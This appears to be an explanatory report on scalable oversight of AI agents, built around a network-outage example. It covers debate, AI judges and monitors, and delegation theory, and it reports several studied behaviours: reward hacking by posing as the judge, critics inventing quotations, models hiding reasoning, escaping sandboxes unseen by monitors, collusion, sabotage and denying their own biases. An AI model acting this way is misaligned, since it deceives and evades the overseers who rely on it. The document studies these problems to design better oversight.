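Debate gained 2.1 of the 4.7 points that true answers would have added, or about 45%. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while the judge kept giving higher rewards. The model had learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held steady near its peak. This stability probably matters more than the 2.1-point gain, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

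The result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer messages and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that models will learn to exploit the judge unless developers add restrictions like this. They also point out that a word limit can stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly.

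The critic didn't become honest either. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it almost stopped doing so because it got more reward when the judge rejected them. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the proposer reply to the critic helped in this case, and training under the weakened judge then reached nearly the same accuracy as training under the normal judge. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding. Rebuttals may therefore matter mainly when the critic is making things up and the judge can't tell.

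In another test, the researchers used the true answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the right verdict, whether by attacking the solution or defending it. The critic learned slowly, even though the same model could learn to recognise wrong solutions, so the difficulty seems to have been persuading the judge. This is evidence against assuming that truth has the advantage.

### Rhetorical tricks

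Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how much style can sway a human judge. Two AI agents argued over which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story with a known solution. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a particular weakness in the judge. Some versions were longer, some used technical jargon, some contained logical fallacies, and some relied on people giving more weight to what they hear first. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

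On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). If a judge would otherwise be right 60% of the time, a trick by the wrong side would lower that to about 51%, and one by the right side would raise it to about 69%. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any one of them.

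The figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric. Liu and colleagues first showed each rewritten debate to six AI judges, and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Debates that failed went back for rewriting. An agent in training would have a similar advantage, though, since it could try many arguments and keep those that work on its judge. The agents in the study also couldn't invent evidence, which a less restricted agent might do.

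Only 30% of participants identified which side was using a trick. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave an explanation. Perhaps attention to evidence protects a judge from rhetoric, or perhaps some stories had clearer physical evidence.

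Judges were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, a gap that looks larger than the effect of the tricks. But each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others, and the first two may just have been easier. After hearing both sides, judges were right about 52% of the time overall, hardly better than if they had picked a suspect at random.

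### When a debate is worth holding

Judges did well in these studies when they could test something for themselves. Khan and colleagues' judges had verified quotations, and Elasky and colleagues' judges could run through a program with the input that the critic said would break it. Human judges did badly on the detective stories, where both sides worked from the same agreed facts and the judge had to decide which interpretation was more convincing. In the outage example, the judge can open the log if the agents disagree about whether the link was dropping data before 2:00. But if they disagree about whether a small memory leak in the update "could plausibly" have stopped the checkout, the judge has to choose between two confident arguments.

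Even a good debate can be worse than deference. Suppose the network agent is right about 80% of outages when it is honest. A judge that picks the right side of a debate 76% of the time, as Khan and colleagues' AI judges did, would do slightly worse than someone who simply believed the network agent. Now suppose the agent deliberately gives a wrong diagnosis in a share s of outages. Believing it is then right

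0.8 × (1 − s)

of the time, which falls below 76% once s exceeds 5%. If the judge is right only 57.6% of the time, like the people in Carro and colleagues' study, s would have to exceed 28%. These figures come from different tasks and assume that debate works equally well against a dishonest agent, so they only illustrate the trade-off. Debate makes most sense when the company has a good judge and a real reason to doubt its best-informed agent. How an agent with its own goals would choose what to reveal is a separate question, and so is what happens as the gap between judge and agent grows, although Elasky and colleagues cite work on scaling laws for oversight which finds that success rates fall.

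The company can test its judge beforehand on past outages with known causes, measuring how well the judge does alone, how well the critic does alone, and how well the judge does after reading the critic. Carro and colleagues report that in 2024 tests by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, debate did not consistently beat a judge that answered without help. If the same is true of the company's judge, the company should skip the debate. If the judge only ever copies the critic, the company should repeat the test with a critic instructed to mislead, because a judge that copies that one too offers no protection.

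The agents can also cooperate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has them work together to reduce their disagreement to a smaller claim that a weak judge can verify. The paper reports that this raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average, and by up to 27.5% in some conditions. Agents that both want the right answer have good reason to cooperate this way. But an agent that wants to keep its release online could steer the others towards a claim that is easy to check but irrelevant, so this procedure relies more on good faith than debate does.

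For the outage, the network agent and one of the other three should each commit to a diagnosis and then write one critique of the other's, in at most 150 words. Each critique should name one fact that would show the other diagnosis to be wrong. The network agent would name the timestamp of the first dropped packet. The other agent might name a copy of the checkout still running the old software, which should work if the update caused the outage. The judge looks up both facts before giving a verdict, and a rebuttal is worth the time only if the judge can't look them up. If the company uses several judges, they should run on different models, read the two critiques in different orders and vote without consulting one another.

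## Putting one AI in charge of others

A simpler arrangement than debate puts one model in charge of others, without two opposing advocates to argue before it. In the outage, this overseer could be a lead agent that decides which agent reads which logs, a judge that accepts or rejects a finished diagnosis, or a monitor that watches the network agent work and blocks a harmful command before it runs. Overseers can also form a chain, in which each model checks one slightly stronger than itself. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models as monitors.

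### A strong overseer or a trusted one

The company has to decide how capable its overseer should be. A strong model can follow a forty-step diagnosis, but if it is a copy of the network agent, or had similar training, it may make the same mistakes or have the same unwanted aims. A weaker model is easier to trust because it is less able to plan and hide a deception, but it will miss errors in work it doesn't understand.

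Suppose the network agent is wrong on 20 of 100 outages. A strong overseer shares 60% of those mistakes, so it accepts 12 wrong diagnoses. It catches 90% of the other 8, or about 7. A weaker overseer from another developer shares only 10% of the mistakes and catches half of the other 18, or 9. The weaker model is the better overseer here, and the strong one would catch more mistakes only if it shared fewer than half of the agent's mistakes. This comparison leaves out the correct diagnoses that each overseer wrongly rejects, and the weaker one would probably reject more of them.

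Copies of a model can behave very similarly. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same project at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their code branch. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that misalignment may also be correlated across copies. An overseer that shared the agent's misaligned aim might notice a false diagnosis and not report it, and making the overseer more capable wouldn't help.

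### Judges that share the worker's mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. They first needed a measure of similarity. Two very accurate models agree on most questions even if their mistakes have nothing in common, so the measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

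similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 70% on questions with four options. By chance they would agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3/3 = 52% of the time. If they agree 76% of the time, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. This measure counts two models that choose different wrong answers as disagreeing, whereas error correlation counts them as failing together.

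Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions without an answer key. The researchers measured the models' similarity and true accuracy from their answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the written answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama had been right on 51% of the multiple-choice questions and the smaller Qwen model on only 41%.

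All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

Goel and colleagues compare AI judges that give higher scores to similar models with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves, but shared mistakes could produce the same pattern without any such preference. Suppose a judge knows the right answer to 80 of 100 questions and accepts any answer that matches its own. Two agents are each right on 70. The first makes 15 of the judge's 20 mistakes, so the judge accepts 65 of its right answers and 15 of its wrong ones, a score of 80%. The second makes only 3 of the judge's mistakes, so the judge accepts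 53 of its right answers and 3 of its wrong ones, a score of 56%. A company relying on this judge would conclude that the first agent was much better informed, although the two are equally accurate.

Choosing a judge from another developer therefore isn't enough. The company should also include the judge when it measures its agents' shared errors, and give the judge evidence to check against, such as the network logs.

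Similarity also matters when a weak model's answers are used to train a stronger one. Across 12 pairs of models, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two were less alike, presumably because the weak model had information that the strong one lacked. Goel and colleagues' paper, like *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If a company upgrades both its agents and its judge, the judge may therefore catch a smaller share of the agents' errors.

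Some later evidence suggests that models treat members of their own family differently. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied whether five models act with consideration for other models' welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration towards their own family. The researchers note that such regard could make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate. This is only indirect evidence about judges, because a model can show consideration for another model without marking it leniently.

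### Measuring how oversight changes with ability

An overseer weaker than the agent it watches will fail sometimes, and the company needs to know how often. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and a model that tries to defeat it, which they call the Houdini. They had many pairs of models play each game and gave every model two ratings, one for overseeing and one for evading. The ratings use the Elo system from chess:

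chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((evader's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

The overseer wins half of the games if the ratings are equal, and about 9% if its rating is 400 points lower.

The researchers then compared each model's skill in a game with its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill to be flat at first, because a player below some minimum ability has no chance, then to rise with ability, and to level off once the player has nothing left to learn, as can happen in noughts and crosses. The results roughly fitted this curve in a simple counting game, where players take turns adding to a total and the first to reach 21 wins, although some of the weaker models were off the curve.

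They then tested four games that are more like real oversight. The last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the model being overseen is 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from general ability | Overseer's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote to find one hidden killer | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side after two models argue | Overseer | 51.7% |
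| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a fault planted in a program | Evader | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is close to the 50% that a judge would get by tossing a coin. In the other three games, a player that acted at random would almost never win. Debate's much higher score is therefore weak evidence in its favour.

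The third column is more encouraging, because in three of the games added capability improved the overseer's skill more than the evader's. In Debate and Wargames, the evader's skill hardly changed. Even in Backdoor Code, reviewers were about as likely to spot a working fault from a stronger model as one from a weaker model, though stronger models wrote working faults more often.

These percentages are rough. The researchers told the models to be deceptive, and models that learned to deceive in training might do it better. In Wargames, another model decided whether the escape had succeeded, so the game partly measures which side tells the more convincing story. Chatbot Arena ratings also depend on what people like to read. The results are a better guide to which kinds of oversight improve with a stronger overseer than to how often a real monitor would fail.

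### When a chain of overseers helps

Engels and colleagues describe nested scalable oversight, in which a weak model approves a slightly stronger one and that model approves the next, so that a weak model doesn't have to oversee a much stronger one. The method is meant for developers who have to approve a series of stronger models, so it wouldn't help with a single outage. Every step has to succeed, because a model approved with a hidden fault becomes the overseer at the next step.

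Their formula shows when the extra steps are worthwhile. Suppose skill at overseeing and skill at evading each rise by one point for every point of general ability, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an evader of equal ability. If the target model is 800 points more able than the first overseer, that overseer is 400 points behind in the game.

| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
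|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 68.3% | 31.9% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 79.9% | 32.6% |

Smaller gaps make each step safer, but every added step is another chance to fail. The best chain here has four steps and still fails two times in three. With eight steps, the chance of success drops to 27%.

The chain helps only because the overseer has an advantage at equal ability. Without that advantage, overseeing a target 400 points ahead succeeds 9.1% of the time with one step and 5.8% with two. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best without it, if skill at overseeing and skill at evading rise equally fast with ability. In Backdoor Code, where the evader gains more from ability, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps and one step for large gaps. A developer should therefore measure whether its overseers can reliably catch models of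 their own level before relying on a chain.

The formula also multiplies the chances together as if the steps were independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors compound or shrink.

### Newer models are harder to monitor

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the usual arrangement, in which one leading agent reviews another agent's actions and the reasoning that agent writes down while planning them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors did far worse without the written reasoning, when they saw only a model's actions and final outputs. It also found that longer reasoning made models easier to monitor.

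Models now need to write down less of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The best earlier model tested could do this for problems that would take about six minutes. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

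AISI also told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identified only by a code name, did so in 32%. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards, so the figure measures the model's ability to escape when asked rather than its tendency to do so. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

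These results make it risky to extrapolate from the flat lines that Engels and colleagues found for evaders in 2025. The tasks were different, but much stronger models now seem better at avoiding a monitor's notice. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected.

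Testing an agent beforehand doesn't fully solve the problem either. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, so its good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real work.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or that takes long reasoning to carry out, so the monitor should read the network agent's reasoning as well as its commands. The company should also limit what the agent can reach, in case the monitor misses something. Whenever the company upgrades the agent, it should measure the monitor's success rate again, because a monitor that caught 90% of planted faults in last year's model may catch far fewer in this year's.

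### What a lead agent adds

Unlike judges and monitors, which check work that other agents have chosen to do, a lead agent decides what work the others do and can combine their evidence. Anthropic's experiments with hidden profiles, which split the facts among the agents, show how much combining evidence could help. After a discussion and a vote, groups of four Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. If all the logs fit into one agent's memory, the company should probably have one agent read everything and decide.

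Simply calling an agent the leader does little. Anthropic also had groups of agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. Naming one of them "CEO" and telling the others to take assignments from it made little difference, and all the games were bad.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) describe in more detail what a leader needs. They had nine copies of one model write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One copy was the project manager and divided the work among the other eight, who were programmers. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It couldn't do both, because catching 95% of the cases among the 100 test patients meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500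 each would bring the average to $1,445.

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and teams chose differently from single agents. Software from a team of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than software from a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two other models.

All these teams had a manager, so the lack of a leader was not the problem. Reviews by the programmers, dedicated reviewers or the manager didn't reliably help either, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling programmers to report safety concerns to the manager also failed. The reliable solution was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one programmer the safety lead, with the power to change any file. The teams'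 safety scores were then in the same range as those of single agents.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. The programmers in a team were less likely to test the complete software. When they saw a harmful result, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's job. A reviewer who approves each part separately can have the same problem, because every part may work as its author intended while the whole misses most of the patients. The safety lead, by contrast, was responsible for the whole result and could fix it.

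*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people. In one test, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight token budget that was too small for everyone's jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent that served all the researchers completed work worth 64% of the best possible total. Opus 5 agents that each served one researcher and could message one another reached only 30%. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

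Adding a lead agent with no jobs of its own improved the results at every team size, whether the lead alone could start and stop jobs or could only give advice. A leader therefore doesn't necessarily need exclusive power. When the lead was also instructed to rank jobs by value, teams with four or eight users did better than a single agent serving everyone, but the largest teams did not.

The stated priorities may matter more than the lead. In a related test, four agents shared a system for checking code and had to decide whose changes to release before a deadline. Opus 5 teams achieved 81% of the best possible value. They reached 97% with a lead, a stated order of priority and a decision to drop the last change. However, Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority did about as well without a lead.

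A leader also needs to read what the others tell it. In another test, agents placed group orders for food or travel and often ignored one user's specific request. Paliskara and colleagues reran the orders that had failed. Opus 5 teams followed the request 47.4% of the time when only a lead could place the order, compared with 45.5% in reruns with no changes. The rate was 73.1% when the software blocked the order until the agent placing it had read its messages. The request had usually been sent to that agent, but the agent often acted before reading it.

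The company could apply both lessons to the outage. It should tell the lead that restoring the checkout matters more than keeping the new release, and its software should block a rollback until the lead has opened the network agent's message about the failing link.

A lead agent is less useful when the agents' instructions conflict. Anthropic gave three agents incompatible goals for the same software, without telling them about one another, and they began sabotaging each other's work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of these conflicts ended by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although the similarly capable Mythos models often locked the others out first. In the outage, a lead agent could order another agent to stop. But if the company has told one agent to protect the new release and another to undo it, a person needs to correct those instructions.

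Agents may also cooperate when the company needs them to stay independent. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that were supposed to compete on price began to collude almost as soon as they could talk privately, and they still matched one another's prices when they could see only a public list. An overseer might also collude with the agents it checks, for example if the company rewards them all for closing outages quickly. The company should therefore reward the overseer for the errors it finds and have technicians inspect some of the diagnoses it approves.

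## What to do when the better-informed agent has different goals

Closer oversight doesn't change the network agent's goals. The agent may have more information about the outage than anyone else, but its instructions or training may still push its answers away from what the company wants. The company can let the agent decide, ask for its advice, or ignore it. Economists have studied this choice with models of a manager and a better-informed employee.

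### Letting the agent decide or asking its advice

Suppose the company has to rent backup servers while technicians replace the cable. The right number is between 0 and 100, every number is equally likely, and only the network agent can work it out. The agent's instructions mention speed but not cost, so it always aims for 10 more than the right number. Measured in hundreds of servers, the right number is θ, between 0 and 1, and the agent's bias b is 0.1. The company's loss is the squared difference between the number it rents and θ.

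If the company ignores the agent, its best choice is 50 servers, and its average loss is 1/12, or 0.083. If it lets the agent decide, the agent rents θ + b and the loss is always b², or 0.010. With this small bias, the company gains far more from the agent's information than it loses by giving up control. But if the agent wants 30 extra servers, the loss from full delegation is 0.090, so the company does better by ignoring the agent.

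If the company instead asks for the number and subtracts 10, an agent that expects this will add 20, the company will learn to subtract 20, and soon no exact number will be credible. Economists call this cheap talk, because the sender can say anything without penalty and the listener can't check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its approach, the agent in effect reveals only a range that contains the number.

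With a bias of 0.1, the most the agent can credibly tell the company is whether the number is above or below 30. The company then rents 15 or 65, the middle of each range. If the right number is exactly 30, the agent wants 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it doesn't care which message it sends. Below 30 it prefers 15, and above 30 it prefers 65, so it has no reason to lie. A range of length l costs l²/12 on average when the number falls in it, which happens with probability l. The company's loss is therefore

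(0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 = 0.031

More ranges would be better, but each must be 4b longer than the one below it to keep the agent honest. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the largest possible number of ranges as

−1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/b), rounded up

There are seven ranges when b is 0.01 and two when b is 0.1. Once b reaches 0.25, there is only one range, so the advice is worthless.

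| Agent's bias | Ignore the agent | Best advice | Full delegation | Delegation with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

In this example, delegation beats advice whenever the advice contains any information. With two ranges, for instance, the expected loss is b² + 1/48 under advice and b² under delegation. Dessein (2002) reached a similar but more general conclusion in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, that a manager should delegate to a better-informed employee instead of consulting them, as long as the conflict between their goals is not too large relative to the manager's uncertainty.

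That uncertainty matters as much as the bias. Full delegation is better than ignoring the agent only when the bias b is below 0.289, the standard deviation of the unknown number. Suppose the company knows from past repairs that it needs between 40 and 60 servers. Renting 50 would then give an average loss of only 0.003, while letting the agent decide would still give 0.010. The company should now ignore the agent, even though the agent's bias and knowledge haven't changed.

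### Putting a cap on the agent's choice

The company can also let the agent choose any number of servers up to a cap. The best cap in this example is 1 − b, or 70 servers for an agent that wants 30 too many. The agent reaches the cap whenever θ is above 1 − 2b. In those cases the right number averages 1 − b, so the cap is the best single number to rent.

When θ is below 1 − 2b, the agent rents b too many and the loss is b². Above that point, the difference between the cap and the right number is spread evenly from −b to b, which contributes 2b³/3 to the average loss. The total is

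(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3

At a bias of 0.3, this comes to 0.054, compared with 0.090 for full delegation and 0.083 for ignoring the agent. The cap helps until the bias reaches 1/2. The cap is then 50 servers and the agent always wants at least 50, so the company gets the same result as if it had ignored the agent.

Alonso and Matouschek studied the general problem in *Optimal delegation* (2008), where a manager commits to a set of permitted decisions and the employee chooses the one they prefer. They found that the best set is a single interval if the two parties' preferences are similar enough. Companies already use such rules with people, for example when a division manager can approve investments up to a certain size.

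A cap works only if the company sticks to it. If an agent with a bias of 10 servers rents 50, the company can infer that 40 would have been enough, and it will be tempted to cancel 10. If it does, the agent will ask for more next time, and the two are back to cheap talk. The earlier paper *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) examines how far a manager's concern for future dealings can prevent this. A company that uses AI agents can write the cap into the software that controls their permissions, which makes it easier to resist changing individual decisions.

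Dessein found that keeping the right to veto an employee's choice usually leaves a manager worse off unless the conflict between their goals is extreme. An employee who expects to be overruled has a reason to propose what the manager will accept, so the proposal reflects less of what the employee knows.

### Agents that choose what to find out

So far we have assumed that the network agent knows the right number from the start. In practice, it has to decide which logs to read and how long to look. Aghion and Tirole argue that authority affects how much effort goes into investigating, because an employee has less to gain from it if their manager may overrule them.

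Suppose the on-call engineer has a 50% chance of finding the best repair herself, and the agent has a 40% chance of finding the repair that it prefers, which is worth 80% as much to the company on average. If she keeps the final say, she uses her own repair when she has one and otherwise accepts the agent's. The expected value, as a share of the best repair's, is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 66%

If she lets the agent decide, it uses its own repair when it has one and otherwise accepts hers:

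0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 62%

Delegation is worse here unless it makes the agent search harder. If the agent's chance of finding its repair rises to 90%, the expected value of delegating is 77%. Delegation breaks even when that chance is about 53%.

This argument for delegation is weaker for AI agents than for employees. The company sets an agent's token budget and can order it to read every log, so the company may not need to offer authority in return for effort. But an agent's effort can depend on its values. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploratory experiment in which models worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

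Authority can also change what an agent investigates. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2017) points out that an expert with the power to decide will study which decision is best for the expert. An expert who can only advise has more reason to study what the decision-maker cares about, because other advice influences the decision less. The network agent might check only speed if it decides how many servers to rent, but check prices too if it has to convince the company.

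Ball and Gao (2024), in *Benefiting from bias*, suggest a rule for agents that would rather not investigate. The company sets a cap and also bans a range of decisions around the one the agent would make without investigating. If the network agent would rent 60 servers without reading the logs, a ban on numbers close to 60 forces it to rent noticeably more or fewer, and it has to read the logs to know which.

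Giving the agent less detail can sometimes work better than any of these rules. *Informational control and organizational design* shows that limiting the precision of an expert's information can reverse Dessein's result and make advice better than delegation. Suppose the agent can learn only which fifth of the scale contains the right number, such as 40 to 60. If it reports this honestly, the company rents 50, the midpoint. An agent with a bias of 10 wants 60, but naming the next fifth would lead the company to rent 70, which is just as far from 60. The agent therefore gains nothing by lying, and the company's loss is 0.2²/12, or about 0.003, which is lower than with a cap. The company could try this by giving the agent hourly traffic figures instead of second-by-second ones. However, if software can work out the right fifth by itself, the company doesn't need the agent.

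### Persuasion without lying

An agent that never lies can still steer a decision by choosing which evidence to produce. In the standard example, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must by law report the result honestly.

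With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation leads to 30 convictions per 100 defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 3/7 of the 70 innocent ones, which is another 30. The judge sees 60 incriminating reports, knows that half of them concern innocent people, and convicts all 60. (When the two verdicts are equally good, the model assumes that the judge picks the one the prosecutor prefers.)

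The judge understands all of this and reasons correctly, but gains nothing from the investigation. Acquitting everyone would give the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100. With the prosecutor's investigation, the judge correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, so the total is still 70. A perfect investigation would have made all 100 verdicts right.

An agent that wants to blame cables could do the same thing by choosing which test to run. If 30 of 100 outages are cable faults, it could choose a test that detects every cable fault but also gives a positive result in 30 of the other 70 outages. It could then report every result truthfully and still get the engineer to blame the cable in 60 of the 100 outages.

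Complete network logs inform the engineer because they would persuade her only if the cable has failed. Manipulation, such as a rhetorical trick, works equally well whether or not it has failed. The prosecutor's investigation is in between, because it leads to the conviction of all of the guilty and 43% of the innocent. It provides some information, but only as much as the prosecutor needs for a conviction. The company can look for this problem by checking whether an agent's reports make the company's decisions more accurate or only change them.

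Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that when the judge chooses the action the prosecutor likes least, the judge is certain that it is right. In their example, the judge acquits only innocent people. The company can use a rougher version of this rule. If an agent known to favour blaming cables reports that the cable is fine, the company has good reason to believe the report.

A stricter standard of proof makes this kind of persuasion harder. If the judge commits to convicting only when guilt is at least 90% likely, the prosecutor's best investigation incriminates the 30 guilty defendants and about 3 innocent ones. The judge is then right about 97% of the time. *Information Bargaining* (2025) tested similar games with OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, and concluded that part of the persuader's advantage comes from moving first. So before the agent starts testing, the company should say what evidence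 it requires. But if it requires 90% certainty and no available test can provide that, the company will never act on a cable fault.

The prosecutor's honesty also depends on having to report every result. If an agent could run the same test four times and show only the positives, it would get at least one positive in 89% of outages where the cable is healthy, assuming the runs are independent. The company can prevent this by reading the results from the agent's tool record instead of its summary.

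### How biased AI advisers behave

These models assume that the company knows the agent's bias and that the agent exploits its advantage as well as it can. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested the second assumption by having eight language models play the adviser in the cheap-talk game. Each language model saw the true number, its own bias and the payoff rule, then sent one message.

In the basic versions of the game, the models usually stated the true number plus their bias rather than giving a vague range. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the numbers they reported were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling them to maximise their own payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference. A listener that knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true number, so the company's loss from using these models' advice would be almost zero, compared with 0.031 for the best equilibrium at a bias of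 0.1.

The newer reasoning models could be strategic. When told how many ranges the equilibrium had, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. Older models never did. But vagueness would not have helped the models in this experiment, because the listener was a program that learned to correct for each model's exaggeration and didn't otherwise react. We therefore can't infer from these results what the models would do if vagueness helped them.

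The experiment also told each model its bias. In practice, an agent's bias may come from its training, and the agent and the company may not know how large it is. Betley and colleagues measured such biases by changing who benefits from an answer while keeping the facts the same. In one test, a user asked for the total number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet: the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause.

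Some models also denied the bias. In one run, the good cause would benefit only if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. According to the summary of its reasoning, the model started at 54 million and worked down to 36 million while repeating that it was giving its honest estimate. Qwen models more often said openly that they were aiming for the good cause. When a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst and mentioned a possible investment, Claude models gave a lower probability if the investment was in Anthropic than if it was in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias.

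Betley and colleagues developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the results don't show which company's models are most biased overall. Many of the biases were small. But the method can reveal aims that came from training, which the company can't find by removing an instruction from a copy of the agent. The company could show the network agent the same logs twice, attributing the update once to the agent's own developer and once to a competitor. If the diagnosis changes, the agent is biased, but even an agent that gives the same diagnosis may care about something the company hasn't thought to vary.

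An agent's bias can also vary by topic. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) made six models choose a side on each of 220 contested questions, then asked them for help with those questions in a separate conversation. The models pushed their own side more than four times as hard on moral questions as on public policy. When a user leaned towards the opposite side, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user and the model agreed. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% didn't mention that the model had a view of its own.

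Neutral answers can hide a bias. Claude Sonnet 5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer both avoided a verdict in about 88% of their replies on public policy. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of those questions and Sonnet on 4%. For the three models with downloadable weights, the researchers could also train probes to identify which side the model favored from its internal activity. For one model that almost always went along with the user's politics, the probe was right 88% of the time, against a baseline of 53%. These questions had no correct answer, so the models may behave differently when diagnosing a fault.

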